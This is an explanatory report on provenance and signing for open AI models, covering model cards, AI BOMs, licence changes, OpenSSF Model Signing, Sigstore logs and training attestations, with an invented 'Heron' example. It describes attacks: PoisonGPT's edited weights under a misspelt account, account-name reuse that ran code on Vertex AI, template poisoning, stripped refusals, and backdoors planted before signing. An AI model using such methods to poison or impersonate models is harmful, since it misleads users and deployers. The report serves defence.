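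For ordinary software, researchers can compare a generated inventory with a known list of components. *A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials* (2026) reports that most studies of this kind found inaccuracies, and that in one of them the tools consistently listed fewer components than the software contained. Different tools also produce different inventories for the same project. Given these errors, inventories generated for models deserve even more suspicion, because a model's training data usually has no reference list to check them against.

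### How publishers declare a parent model

The parent model is the most important entry for tracing a derivative, but Erfan and colleagues report no figure for it in their field-by-field results. The evidence on this entry comes from studies of the hub's own metadata.

The parent tag on Hugging Face comes from the "base_model" field, which the publisher fills in within the metadata at the top of the model card. For a merge, the publisher enters a list of models. The hub infers whether the derivative is a fine-tune, an adapter, a merge or a quantized copy, though the publisher can set this explicitly. It displays the parent on the derivative's page and lets users search for everything derived from a given model. Many software libraries add metadata automatically during an upload, which helps when publishers wouldn't otherwise add it. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* encourages people who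 publish quantized versions to fill in the field.

The instructions do not mention any step in which the hub compares the derivative with its declared parent. Someone who modifies a model can therefore name the wrong parent by mistake or falsely name a more reputable one.

In August 2025, 29.6% of the 1.92 million models on the hub declared a parent, according to Jewitt and colleagues. In an older, undated count from librarian-bots' *Base model explorer*, the share was 37.61% of about 889,000 models. If the two counts are comparable, the number of models without a declared parent has grown faster than the number with one.

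Some of the models behind the 70% figure have no parent because their developers trained them from scratch, though nobody knows how many. The figure therefore doesn't show that 70% of publishers are hiding something. Even careful readers find it hard to tell whether a model has a parent. The annotators for *Economies of Open Intelligence* sometimes had to consult research papers and code repositories to answer questions that included whether a model was derived from another.

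Model cards may omit a model's parent or name the wrong one. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) examined over 800,000 models and found that at least 36% had no card. It used a language model to sort the remaining cards and classified about 35% of them as containing nothing useful about the model's origin, which left about 330,000 informative cards. Based on a manual inspection of 500 randomly chosen cards, it estimated that fewer than half of the informative ones named the actual parent. The others often named only the root of the model family.

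This is a rough estimate that predates much of the hub's growth, but the error it describes is serious for accountability. Suppose smallbits, who quantized Heron-Free, had entered "Heron" as the parent. The entry would be loosely true, since Heron is an ancestor, but it would omit quietfox, and the record would name only smallbits and Aldermoor.

The text of a model card sometimes identifies a parent when the metadata does not. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) reports a test on 2,055 derivatives, 94% of them fine-tunes, with the metadata block removed from each card. A simple program extracted every model name from the remaining text. The correct parent was among those names in 54.3% of cases, and when it was, it was almost always listed first. Quietfox's copied card would probably still mention Heron repeatedly, so a reader could likely identify the parent even though the parent field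 is empty.

A test like this needs a known answer for every model, however, so it leaves out derivatives whose parents nobody has recorded. People who modify a model and want to hide its origin are probably more careful about the text than the average publisher, so the method would do worse on their models, which are the cases that matter most.

### Licences that change or disappear

When a model's record names its parent, researchers can compare the two models' licences. Laufer and colleagues compared 320,065 such pairs and found different licences in 14.98% of them, or about 48,000. The changes were mostly from commercial developers' restrictive licences to permissive ones, which allow almost any use, or copyleft ones, which require derivatives to keep the same terms.

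Some licences allow derivatives to be released under a different licence, but the researchers give examples of changes that look hard to justify. Google's Gemma licence forbids certain uses and requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include the agreement. When the licence on a Gemma derivative changes, it most often becomes Apache-2.0 or MIT, which contain no such restrictions. Some models derived from parents with a non-commercial licence carry the MIT licence, which permits sale.

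Laufer and colleagues suggest that pressure towards openness outweighs the fear of enforcement. Carelessness would produce much the same pattern, because publishers can choose from a menu of common licences and may pick a familiar one. The data can't distinguish between the two explanations. The 15% figure also covers only declared parents, and publishers who declare a parent may well be more careful about licences than those who don't.

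A derivative model's card is on average about half as long as its parent's, and about 30% of derivatives have cards containing a phrase such as "automatically generated".

Even a model whose licence label is unchanged may lack the licence text or copyright notice. The MIT, Apache-2.0 and BSD-3-Clause licences allow people to redistribute a work only if they keep both. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues checked 4,077 models labelled with one of these licences. Only 4.2% included the full licence text, and 3.2% included both the text and a copyright notice. Of the 16,408 GitHub applications in the same study, 74.2% had both.

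Prominent organisations did no better. Of 462 models and datasets from fifteen of them, seven met both conditions. The researchers attribute the problem to differences between GitHub, where programmers are used to adding a licence file, and Hugging Face, where most publishers put licence information in the model card.

A licence field appears in 73.14% of AI BOMs, but it usually holds only a label. The label is useful for searching, but someone who modifies a model can't pass on a licence text and copyright notice that the original never included. The researchers, who stress that they are not lawyers, argue that this leaves the permission itself uncertain. The notice, which only 4.8% of the models had, also matters for accountability because it names a rights holder.

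Even when a model has a notice, applications that use the model rarely include it. The researchers followed 2,104 links from properly documented models to applications that use them and found the model's notice in 5.75% of cases. They searched for the exact wording, ignoring punctuation and capitalization, so they would have missed a paraphrase.

Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) audited licence conflicts more broadly in an earlier paper, *From Hugging Face to GitHub*. They collected metadata on 1.6 million models and 364,917 datasets, then searched GitHub for Python code that loads one of the more popular models. They grouped the licences into categories and wrote rules for which combinations conflict. By these rules, 17.5% of 79,667 links between datasets and models had conflicting licences, as did 35.5% of 362,424 links between models and applications.

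The second figure depends heavily on which licence-compatibility rules are applied. When the researchers used a compatibility table from the EU instead, it fell from 35.5% to 3.2%. Most of the difference comes from licences written for machine learning, which the older EU table handles poorly. These licences often require an application to pass on the model's terms. A developer might put their own code under MIT and still include those terms separately, so some of the conflicts may not be breaches.

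The 2025 audit did not compare parent models with their derivatives, so the 15% from Laufer and colleagues is more relevant to a chain like Heron's. Both studies rely on the labels publishers chose, so if quietfox had put a false licence on Heron-Free, neither method could have detected the error from that label alone.

### What can be learned from the publisher's own word

Some fields in a generated inventory are more trustworthy than others because the software that runs the model depends on them. Among the records that Erfan and colleagues generated, 61.65% included the type of tokenizer and 58.99% the size of its vocabulary, far more than included datasets. A false entry for either in the configuration file would probably stop the model from working properly, but the model would run the same with a false entry for its training data or parent model.

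For those other fields, a generated inventory shows only that a certain account made certain statements about a model. The statements can still be useful, because software can compare them and flag a derivative whose licence is looser than its parent's, or a card whose test results are identical to those on the parent's card. Neither proves wrongdoing, but both are good reasons to ask the publisher about it.

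The date of the record matters too. If Marlowe had generated inventories for Heron-Free-4bit and its declared parent on the day it chose the model, it would have recorded quietfox's account name before the repository disappeared. If the generator had also picked up the claimed 97% refusal rate, Marlowe could have shown that it relied on that claim. To check the claim, Marlowe would have had to send the model a few hundred dangerous requests and count the refusals, which it could have done in an afternoon without an AI BOM.

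## How model signing works and what a signature proves

Anyone who republishes a model can edit its AI BOM and model card. A signature lets a recipient detect any change made to the files after signing, though it can't prevent one. It also ties the files to a particular key or login. Signatures are mainly useful against impersonation, which has been fairly easy on model hubs.

### Impersonation on model hubs

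In July 2023 the French company Mithril Security took GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, and edited its weights so that it named Yuri Gagarin as the first person on the moon. It then uploaded the result to Hugging Face under the account name "EleuterAI", without the h. The edited model behaved normally on other questions and scored almost the same as the original on a standard benchmark, so ordinary testing would probably have missed the change. Mithril called the demonstration PoisonGPT.

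*Model Namespace Reuse*, published in 2025 by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes an attack that uses a model's correct name. Even a careful reader would have no misspelling to spot. Unit 42 found that when an owner deleted a Hugging Face account, anyone could register the account name again. The new owner could then recreate the old model's address, and any program that fetched the model by name would download the replacement.

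Transferring a model to a new owner left a similar gap. Hugging Face redirects requests from the old address to the new one, but according to SC Media the redirect stopped working if someone re-registered the old account name and uploaded a model with the same title. The researchers also tried the attack on Google's Vertex AI, a cloud service that still listed a model from a deleted account as verified. They registered the deleted account's name and uploaded a model containing code that connected back to their servers. SecurityWeek reported that when Vertex AI deployed the model, the researchers gained access to the environment running it. They also demonstrated the attack on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry.

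Reusing a deleted account's name can also make lineage records wrong. In the invented Heron chain, quietfox deleted only the Heron-Free repository. If quietfox had deleted the whole account, a stranger could have registered the name and published a different model as Heron-Free. The parent tag on smallbits's quantized copy would then have pointed to the wrong model.

### From a folder of files to a signature

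The leading format for signing models is OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS). The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), part of the Linux Foundation, released version 1.0 of the software in April 2025, and Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, announced the formal specification that June. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) explains the layers of the format, which the software builds in this order:

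1. It computes a hash of every file in the model's folder, usually with SHA-256. It skips the files that the version-control system Git keeps for its own use.
2. It writes a manifest, a list that pairs each file's path with its hash.
3. It puts the manifest into an in-toto statement, a standard format for claims about files, and signs the statement.
4. It places the statement and the signature in a single envelope, then adds whatever a verifier will need to check them, such as a public key or a certificate. The result is called a Sigstore bundle, and the software saves it as a small separate file, by default "model.sig".

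To verify the model, the recipient runs the same software on the downloaded folder. The software checks the signature on the statement and, if it is valid, hashes the files again and compares the results with the manifest, as Red Hat's *Model Transparency* describes.

If each file is signed separately, someone could combine the weights from one release with the tokenizer from another, and every signature would still be valid. Signing one manifest prevents this and also allows the software to hash files in parallel. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a guide from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), adds that a user who needs only some of the files can check just those. This helps when a repository offers the same model in several formats.

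A signature stored in a separate file works with any model format and leaves the model itself unchanged, but someone who modifies the model can remove the signature by deleting that file.

A signature protects only the files listed in its manifest. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through the templates that software wraps around a user's input. When a publisher signs only the weights, the signature often doesn't cover these templates. Signing the whole release and checking the signature when the model runs would stop the attack, but the paper describes this practice as rare on open hubs.

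### One altered byte

Suppose Aldermoor signed Heron, and Marlowe had chosen Heron instead of the quantized derivative. Marlowe downloads the model from a mirror where an intruder has changed one byte in the third weight file. At 16 bits per weight, that is half of one of the model's 8 billion weights. The hashes below are invented and show only the first eight of 64 characters.

| File | Hash in the signed manifest | Hash of Marlowe's copy |
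|---|---|---|
| README.md (the model card) | 3fd8105a | 3fd8105a |
| config.json | a41f09c2 | a41f09c2 |
| tokenizer.json | 7be3d510 | 7be3d510 |
| weights-1 | 0c95ee87 | 0c95ee87 |
| weights-2 | d26a4b13 | d26a4b13 |
| weights-3 | 58f7c09e | e3104ad6 |
| weights-4 | 91bb627f | 91bb627f |

The signature on the manifest is valid because the intruder didn't change the manifest. But the comparison then fails on the third weight file, so the software rejects the whole model. Red Hat demonstrates this with IBM's Granite 3.2. After signing the model and verifying it successfully, Red Hat deletes the configuration file and runs the check again, which fails with the error "Signature mismatch".

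The intruder could also replace the old hash in the manifest with the new one. The files would then match the manifest, but the signature would no longer match the statement containing the manifest. Without Aldermoor's private key, the intruder could only sign with a different key. That signature would be mathematically valid, and the software would reject it only if Marlowe had set it to require Aldermoor's signature.

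The verifier therefore has to know in advance whose signature to look for. The fake EleutherAI account could have signed its model under its own misspelt name, and the check would have succeeded for any user who copied the expected identity from the fake model's page. The intruder's easiest option is to delete the signature file, which works on anyone who doesn't require a signature.

### Keys, certificates and logins

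OMS lets signers choose how to prove who they are. The simplest method is a bare key pair. Nothing in the public key identifies its owner, so Marlowe would need to get Aldermoor's public key from a source it trusts.

A certificate is a signed document that ties a public key to a name. Usually, a certificate authority checks the applicant and signs the certificate, and the verifier trusts the authority's judgement. A company can run an authority for its own staff. The signer can also issue a certificate to itself, but then no outsider has confirmed the name, and Red Hat warns that many organisations' security policies discourage this.

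All these methods require somebody to guard a private key for months or years. If the key leaks, anyone who has it can sign malicious models in the owner's name until verifiers stop accepting it. OMS supports keeping the key on a dedicated hardware device, but this is a lot to ask of a hobbyist who publishes adapters.

Keyless signing, which Google (2025) recommends as the default for models, avoids the long-term key. It relies on Sigstore, a free public service for signing software. When an engineer at Aldermoor runs the signing command, a login page opens, and the engineer logs in with a Google, GitHub or Microsoft account. The provider issues a token that confirms the account. Sigstore's certificate authority accepts the token and issues a certificate that ties a new public key to that account. The software then signs the manifest with the matching private key. The certificate lasts just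 long enough to sign one model, so the engineer has no key to protect afterwards.

The verifier supplies the account name and login provider it expects, and the software rejects signatures from any other combination. The signer can also be an automated process. A certificate issued to a build on GitHub identifies the workflow file that ran, which can be more useful than an engineer's email address.

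Someone who steals the engineer's login can still sign as Aldermoor. Keyless signing shifts responsibility for protecting the signer's identity to companies that specialize in login systems, which is probably an improvement for most people. The signature doesn't necessarily reveal who the signer is, since an account can be pseudonymous.

### What the public log adds

Because the certificate expires so quickly, anyone who checks the signature a year later needs evidence that the signer used the certificate while it was valid. Sigstore provides this evidence through a transparency log, which is a public list of signing events. The log's operator can add entries but can't change or remove them without detection.

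The log organises its entries in a hash tree. With four entries whose hashes are h₁ to h₄, the operator combines them in pairs until one hash, the root, remains:

root = H(H(h₁, h₂), H(h₃, h₄))

To prove that the third entry is in the log, the operator supplies h₄ and H(h₁, h₂), where H is the hash function. The verifier combines these with h₃ and checks that the result equals the published root. The proof stays short as the log grows. For a million entries it takes about 20 hashes, because doubling one 20 times gives roughly a million. The Sigstore bundle includes this proof alongside the certificate, so people can verify the model long after the certificate has expired, as Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains.

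The log also helps signers, provided someone monitors it. If a thief or a rogue employee signs a model as Aldermoor, the log publicly records the signing, and Aldermoor can find it by searching for its own identity. Red Hat advises signers to monitor the log for this reason.

Google makes the stronger claim that the log ensures every user gets exactly the same model, which seems to go too far. If Aldermoor's account signed two different versions of Heron, both would verify and Marlowe's software would accept either one, though anyone who checked the log could see the second signature.

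The log's most interesting property for accountability is that a signer can't remove an entry. If quietfox had signed Heron-Free through Sigstore, deleting the repository would not have removed the log entry. If Marlowe had also kept the files and the bundle, it could have shown that quietfox's account signed those exact files at a certain time. But quietfox had no reason to sign, and the hub didn't require it.

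### What a valid signature establishes

Suppose Marlowe checks an untampered copy of Heron and the check succeeds. If Aldermoor used keyless signing, Marlowe can conclude that the files on its disk match the manifest and that someone with access to Aldermoor's account approved them at about the time given in the log. If Aldermoor used a bare key, Marlowe can conclude that whoever holds the key approved the files and that nobody has changed them since.

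The signature doesn't show that the model is safe. If an intruder planted a hidden behaviour before Aldermoor signed, the tampered model would pass verification just as a clean one would. Google says its guarantee assumes that nobody has compromised the training infrastructure. CoSAI recommends signing as soon as training ends and again at publication, because an insider could alter the model between the two.

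Nor does it show that the model is well trained. CoSAI lists performance, fairness and robustness among the things a signature doesn't inherently guarantee.

In the example, the model card is one of the signed files, so Marlowe can be sure that Aldermoor published the 97% refusal rate. Aldermoor can't later deny having made the claim or quietly lower the number. But as with quietfox's copied card, the signature doesn't make the figure true.

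A signature also doesn't show where the model came from. The manifest contains hashes of the finished files but doesn't identify a parent model. A signer could add a claim about training or ancestry to the signed statement, but the signature would show only who made the claim.

A signature doesn't show that the signer made the model. Quietfox could download Aldermoor's Heron and sign it, unchanged, under its own name. CoSAI presents signing as a way for developers to assert ownership, because an impostor can't pass off a model as Aldermoor's if Aldermoor signs everything it releases. That protects Aldermoor against impersonation, but does much less to stop others from claiming its model as their own.

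Finally, the model may be out of date. If Aldermoor releases a corrected version of Heron, the flawed version still has its genuine signature, so a mirror site could serve it and the check would succeed.

CoSAI distinguishes three kinds of claim about a model: integrity claims that it has a certain hash, provenance claims about how it was made, and property claims such as a test score. A plain OMS signature makes only an integrity claim. For all three kinds, CoSAI expects recipients to decide which identities they trust, and to trust an identity less if one of its claims turns out to be false. This gives Aldermoor a reason to be truthful, but not quietfox, who can open a new account.

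CoSAI also makes the much stronger claim that signing makes producers "immune to claims of negligence or liability" when something fails. That is hard to accept. A signature could help Aldermoor show that someone else altered a model after release, but if the fault was already in the signed files, the signature would be good evidence against Aldermoor.

### What one step of fine-tuning does to the parent's signature

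In its simplest form, one step of fine-tuning is

new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

where the gradient measures how the model's error responds to that weight and the learning rate controls the size of the step. Take a weight of 0.5, a gradient of 0.5 and a learning rate of 0.001. The new weight is 0.4995. In the common 16-bit format known as half precision, a computer stores 0.5 as the two bytes 38 00 (in hexadecimal notation). The nearest value it can store to 0.4995 is about 0.49951, which it writes as 37 FE. Both bytes are different, so the file's hash is different too, and Aldermoor's signature no longer verifies.

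Learning rates for large models are usually much smaller than this, and at 16-bit precision some changes are so small that rounding removes them. That hardly matters in a model with 8 billion weights, because a single changed weight is enough to invalidate the signature.

A failed signature check looks the same whether the model was fine-tuned for one step or a month, corrupted during download or completely replaced. Someone who modifies a model therefore has no reason to keep the parent's signature with the derivative, and an honest modifier has to remove it. Under CoSAI's guide, anyone who fine-tunes or quantizes a model should sign the result again. The new signature covers the new bytes. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) points out that a signature on a quantized copy shows who holds the key but doesn't show that the copy was faithfully derived from the signed source.

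An adapter published by itself is an exception. It doesn't change the parent model's files, so Marlowe could check Heron against Aldermoor's signature and the adapter against the modifier's. The two signatures identify both parties, but these separate checks no longer work once someone merges the adapter into the weights.

A full derivative may also keep some of the parent's hashes. Fine-tuning often leaves the tokenizer unchanged, so the tokenizer hash in Aldermoor's manifest might match that of Heron-Free's tokenizer. A match would be useful but weak evidence of ancestry, because unrelated models can share a tokenizer, and quietfox could prevent a match by adding a space to the file.

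### The cost of hashing large models

Computing a signature takes milliseconds, but hashing the weights means reading every byte. Spoczynski and Melara (2025) estimate in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* that a CPU can need several minutes to hash a 100-gigabyte model. That delay may be acceptable once, after a download, but it is more of a burden for a company that starts new copies of a model all day as demand changes and wants to check each one.

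*Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) moves hashing from the main processor to the graphics processor (GPU) that runs the model. In the paper's tests, hashing the 8.6-gigabyte GPT2-XL, which has 1.6 billion weights, took up to 26 seconds on the main processor, depending on the hash function. At that slowest rate, Marlowe's 4-gigabyte file would take about 12 seconds.

Each step of an ordinary hash function depends on the one before, so it can't use the thousands of small processing units in a GPU. Sentry cuts the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes, hashes the blocks at the same time and combines the results in a hash tree, as the transparency log does with its entries. The final hash differs from an ordinary SHA-256 hash of the same data, so the signer and the verifier must both use the tree method.

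Its fastest version with hash trees was between 11 and 269 times as fast as the main processor. The higher figure is for GPT2-XL with the SHA-3 hash function. With SHA-256, which most signers use, the gain on the same graphics card was at most 30-fold, because modern processors have special instructions that speed up SHA-256. On an A100, a data-centre GPU, the SHA-256 gain reached 52-fold for GPT2-XL. These gains are still large, but the largest model tested was small by current standards.

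Sentry also leaves less time for an intruder with access to the machine to change the weights between the check and their use. It hashes the weights after they reach the GPU's memory, immediately before use, whereas software that checks a file on disk may load it a minute later. The tokenizer and the configuration still need a separate check.

Spoczynski and Melara of Intel propose a similar design that would also use protected hardware to prove that nobody interfered with the check. They describe a delay of less than a millisecond per gigabyte, which looks optimistic because it would mean reading memory at over a terabyte per second, about the speed they give for GPU memory in general. The hardware proof depends on Intel features that were not yet available when they wrote.

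A company that checks a model only when it downloads it can simply hash the files as they arrive. In *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, Kliukovkin (2026) found that this added less than 0.1% to the delivery time, while a separate pass after the download added up to 53%. A 70-billion-weight model of 140 gigabytes took 40.7 minutes to download in these tests, and a processor can easily hash data arriving at that speed. The time hashing takes is therefore a poor reason not to check a download, though it remains a real concern for repeated checks.

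### Who signs and who checks

Among the large publishers, NVIDIA has gone furthest in signing its models. According to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed every model it publishes in NGC, its own model catalogue, since March 2025. It uses certificates rather than keyless signing and signs each model just before publication. The catalogue marks signed models with a badge.

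Other companies made some of these models. NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* uses Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion weights as its example. A successful check proves that NVIDIA published those files, but the user has to trust that NVIDIA obtained them from Meta and prepared them properly.

To check the signature, the user has to find the right version in a configuration file, download the model, its signature and NVIDIA's certificate, and then run the verification command. NVIDIA's deployment software automatically checks downloaded files for errors but doesn't verify the signature. The certificate comes from the same NGC service as the model, so an intruder who took over that service might be able to replace both. A user could guard against this by keeping a copy of the certificate from an earlier download.

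Kaggle, Google's hub for models and datasets, has tried to make signing automatic. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) lists it among the hubs that have integrated OMS, but describes only a prototype and an experiment. In the prototype, Kaggle signs each model during upload, using the uploader's Kaggle account as the identity, then verifies the signature and displays the result. Publishers would not have to install anything, and most of them probably wouldn't sign their models otherwise.

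However, tying signatures to hub accounts would bring back the problem of reused names. If a hub let a stranger register a deleted account name, the stranger's signatures could carry the same identity as the original owner's. A hub could avoid this by retiring old names or including a permanent account number in the certificate.

IBM is the clearest example of an open-weight developer that signs its models on Hugging Face, where it introduced signatures for all its Granite 4.0 models. It uses keyless signing with its own login service, and IBM's *Signature verification* still describes the feature as experimental. It is less clear how many other open-model developers sign their releases.

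Hugging Face also supports an older method, in which users sign individual commits (saved changes to a repository). *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) examined models with at least five commits and found that about 1,240 of 2.02 million commits from 2023, or 0.06%, had a signature. The hub marked only 296 of those signatures as valid. The researchers couldn't determine why the rest failed, because Hugging Face did not publish its users' public keys. These figures predate OMS and don't describe current practice.

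Signing is more common for other software. *Claimed or Attested?* (2026) found signatures on 17.59% of 5.87 billion commits across public software projects. On Maven Central, a library of Java software that has required signatures since 2005, 97.1% of files were signed in 2023. About a quarter of the Maven signatures didn't verify, mostly because of expired or missing keys. Requiring signatures gets people to sign, but it doesn't ensure that the signatures can be verified.

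Verification lags behind signing. Kliukovkin notes that checking signatures when a company deploys a model is still manual, and has proposed building the check into KServe, a widely used open-source system for running models. The component that downloads the model would stop if the signature was missing or came from the wrong party.

The same proposal includes a simpler safeguard called pinning, which needs no signature. Marlowe would record the hashes of the model it tested, and the software would reject anything else. This would stop a model published under a reused account name from replacing the one Marlowe had chosen. Pinning can't help with the first download or a new version, because Marlowe has no earlier hash to compare. A signature from a known publisher is useful in those cases.

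Neither method would have changed the outcome in the Heron case. Marlowe's file was exactly the one that smallbits published, so a pinned hash would have matched, and a signature from smallbits would have been valid. A rule that allowed only models signed by a short list of known developers would have kept Heron-Free-4bit off the website, but it would probably also have ruled out most of the other quantized copies that fit on Marlowe's hardware.

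## Signed statements about how a model was made

A signature on a model's files shows which key or account approved them, but not how the model was made. A provenance attestation adds that information. It identifies the model by hash and contains a claim of a declared type, for example that the model was made by fine-tuning Heron on a certain dataset. Whoever makes the claim signs it.

An AI BOM can list the same parent model and dataset as an attestation, but *Agentic process evidence* (2026) treats it as a record of composition because it describes what an artifact contains, not the process that produced it. A more practical difference is that an attestation must include a hash and a signature, which are optional in SPDX and CycloneDX.

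### The in-toto format

The proposals for models mostly build on in-toto, the format that OMS signatures also use. Its original purpose was to sign a record of each step in a software supply chain. As in-toto's *Statement layer specification* defines it, a statement has a subject, a predicate type and a predicate. The subject is one or more artifacts with their hashes, the predicate type identifies the kind of claim, and the predicate holds the details. An honest quietfox could have signed this statement about Heron-Free:

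```json
{
  "subject": [
    {
      "name": "Heron-Free",
      "digest": { "sha256": "b7402e1d..." }
    }
  ],
  "predicateType": "urn:example:fine-tuning",
  "predicate": {
    "parent": { "sha256": "6ad3f215..." },
    "dataset": { "sha256": "4e19c6a3..." },
    "program": "finetune.py",
    "epochs": 3
  }
}
```

The example shortens the hashes and leaves out the line that gives the format's version. It also uses one root hash for each model instead of a hash for every file. CoSAI suggests this so that different documents can refer to a model by a single value.

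The name in the subject is optional, and only the hash determines whether the statement applies to a given file. A subject can list hashes made by several methods, and a file only has to match one of them. The verifier therefore has to reject outdated methods for which people know how to build two different files with the same hash.

Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) point out in *Attesting LLM Pipelines* that this prevents a claim about one model from being transferred to another. If Aldermoor had published Heron's 97% refusal rate as a signed attestation, quietfox could still have copied it along with the model card, but a verifier would have rejected it because the hash would not have matched Heron-Free. To keep the number, quietfox would have had to sign a new claim, or leave the number in the unsigned card and hope that nobody asked for an attestation.

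Someone other than the developer can sign a statement. For example, an outside laboratory could test Heron and sign its own result, and a verifier could then decide whose figure to believe. Signers can also define their own predicate types, although in-toto's maintainers offer a vetted set for common uses.

Tan and colleagues say a training attestation should cover the data, the code, the software environment, the hyperparameters, the hardware and a log of the run. They propose a gate that checks these claims before an organisation uses a model, then admits, blocks or quarantines it. The gate would probably quarantine Heron-Free-4bit, which has no attestation, until somebody at Marlowe decided what to do with it. Their position paper includes a plan for tests but no results, and they accept that a subtle backdoor could get through.

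### The SLSA build levels

A signed statement can still be false, so it matters who signs it. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a specification for recording how developers build software, or turn source code into a finished program. Its *Build* track describes four levels.

| Level | What it requires | How hard the record is to forge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing | There may be no record |
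| 1 | A record of how the build happened, possibly unsigned | Trivial |
| 2 | A hosted build platform that generates and signs the record | Takes a deliberate attack, which may be easy |
| 3 | A platform that also isolates builds from one another and from the signing key | Beyond most attackers |

From level 2 upwards, the platform writes the record instead of the developer. It runs the build on its own machines and signs an account of what it ran. At level 2, the developer's code may still be able to reach the signing credentials or affect another build, but level 3 rules out both.

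SLSA expects level 2 to deter people who face legal or financial risk, such as employees who could lose their jobs, a group that includes Aldermoor's staff but not quietfox.

In 2023 Google proposed applying SLSA to models by treating training as a build and training data as a dependency. It saw no need for special extensions, but acknowledged that SLSA needed more work on describing datasets and pretrained models, which are the most important entries in the provenance of a derivative model. Google suggested using existing build services only for training that doesn't need GPUs or similar chips, which excludes nearly all language models.

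Even a good platform can produce an incomplete record. SLSA's provenance format lists a build's dependencies only "if known", so the record could omit data that a training program downloads partway through. A large laboratory may also own the cluster on which it trains. The same company then signs as both platform and developer, so separating the two roles gives an outsider much less assurance.

### AIBoMGen: a platform that records the training run

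Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues (2026), in *AIBoMGen*, describe a working prototype in which an independent platform does the training and the signing. (It is a different system from AIGen, the generator that reads MLflow logs.) A job goes through these steps:

1. An engineer uploads a model, a dataset and the training settings. The engineer can't log in to the training machine or run any code on it.
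2. The platform trains the model inside a container, a software environment closed off from the rest of the machine.
3. It records the settings, the software environment and the computing resources used.
4. It hashes the inputs and outputs, lists the hashes in an in-toto record and signs the record.
5. It generates a CycloneDX AI BOM that refers to the in-toto record, signs that too, and saves everything in storage that only the platform can write to.

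Anyone with the platform's public key can later check the AI BOM, the in-toto record or a single file. The platform can also rehash everything in storage to look for changes.

This improves on a generator that works from a finished repository. If the engineer claims to have used one dataset but uploads another, the AI BOM will contain the hash of the uploaded dataset. The engineer also can't skip the record, because the platform produces one for every job.

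The design protects against dishonest users but assumes an honest platform. Vandendriessche and colleagues go through the main kinds of attack and state what remains possible after their countermeasures:

| Target | Countermeasures | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Uploaded files | Safe loading, format checks, isolation | A well-formed but poisoned or biased dataset passes |
| The training process | Containers with few privileges, no user code | Someone escapes from the container or finds a flaw in the interface |
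| Finished files | Hashes, signatures, restricted storage | Someone steals the signing key |
| User accounts | Login through Microsoft's Azure | Someone steals a login, and no alarm goes off |

The prototype signs everything with a single key pair, so anyone who stole the private key could forge a record for any model. Vandendriessche and colleagues recommend keeping the key in dedicated hardware and replacing it regularly.

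They report that the platform reliably detects unauthorised changes to the files it has recorded. Generating the AI BOM took between 0.35 and 0.39 seconds on average, whether training ran for 5 epochs (passes through the data) or 100. That was about 3% of the training time for the shortest runs and 0.2% for the longest.

These tests ran on one machine with a consumer graphics card. Varying the number of epochs was an easy test, because hashing takes longer as files grow and more epochs don't make the files larger. At the slowest rate that Gan and Ghodsi measured on a CPU, hashing a terabyte of training data would take about 50 minutes. That is little compared with a training run of several weeks, so the added time is probably not the main obstacle.

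The restrictions on users are a bigger obstacle. The platform supports only classification and regression tasks on images and tables, using Google's TensorFlow software, and accepts no custom training code. Nobody could train or fine-tune Heron on it. Vandendriessche and colleagues defend the ban on custom code because a user who could run arbitrary code might falsify the record. They hope that trusted execution environments will eventually allow more freedom.

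*Operationalising Artificial Intelligence Bills of Materials (AIBOMs) for Verifiable AI Provenance* (Radanliev, Santos and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for research on sensitive data. Unlike AIBoMGen, it runs its recording programs inside the same container as the job. This suits an institution that controls its own jobs, but much less would separate a hostile user from the recording programs than on AIBoMGen.

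AIBoMGen also has no record of what happened to a file before the upload. If a future version supported language models, Quietfox could remove Heron's refusals off the platform, upload the result as the base model, and run one short round of harmless training. The platform would issue a genuine AI BOM with a correct hash for the base model, but that hash wouldn't match anything Aldermoor had published. A careful verifier would notice that the base model was unknown but learn nothing else about it. Linking AI BOMs into a full lineage is listed as future work.

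Someone would also have to run such a platform and pay for the computing. Vandendriessche and colleagues suggest that a government consumer protection agency could back it, which would give verifiers a reason to trust the operator.

### Linking statements into a chain

CoSAI expects organisations to adopt signed records in three stages. First, they sign each finished model as a sealed package, which is roughly what NVIDIA and IBM do now. Next, they link each signature to those of the model's dependencies, including its parent model. Finally, they add structured attestations about training, properties and legal compliance, and use software to reject models that don't meet their policies.

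With linked signatures, smallbits's record would refer to quietfox's, which would refer to Aldermoor's. A modifier who had checked the parent's claims could also include them in a new attestation. CoSAI acknowledges that many parent models won't have the necessary records, so smallbits could do everything right and still have nothing to link to. CoSAI recommends checking whatever part of the chain exists.

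The tools for the final stage are unfinished. OpenSSF (2025) was working with CoSAI to extend the OMS signature format to include training data sources, the model version and the hardware used.

TAIBOM, the scheme that Safronov and colleagues propose, specifies the links in more detail. Each dataset, training program, configuration and set of weights has its own signed and versioned record. The record for the weights links to the configuration, the training program and a "data pack" that lists the datasets. The record for the deployed system links to the weights. A company can follow the links from a faulty training library to every model that depended on it, and compare hashes to find models that share a dataset.

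SPDX 3.0.1 has relationship types that show whether a dataset was used for training or testing, although Safronov and colleagues contrast TAIBOM with SPDX by saying that SPDX cannot express this. TAIBOM's advantage is therefore mainly that it requires signatures.

They also present signed hashes as a defence against data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful examples in a training set. The hashes would reveal examples added after the signing, but not those already there. For datasets too large to hash in full, they suggest signing a sample of the data. This takes less computation, but anyone who knows which parts the signer left out can change them unnoticed.

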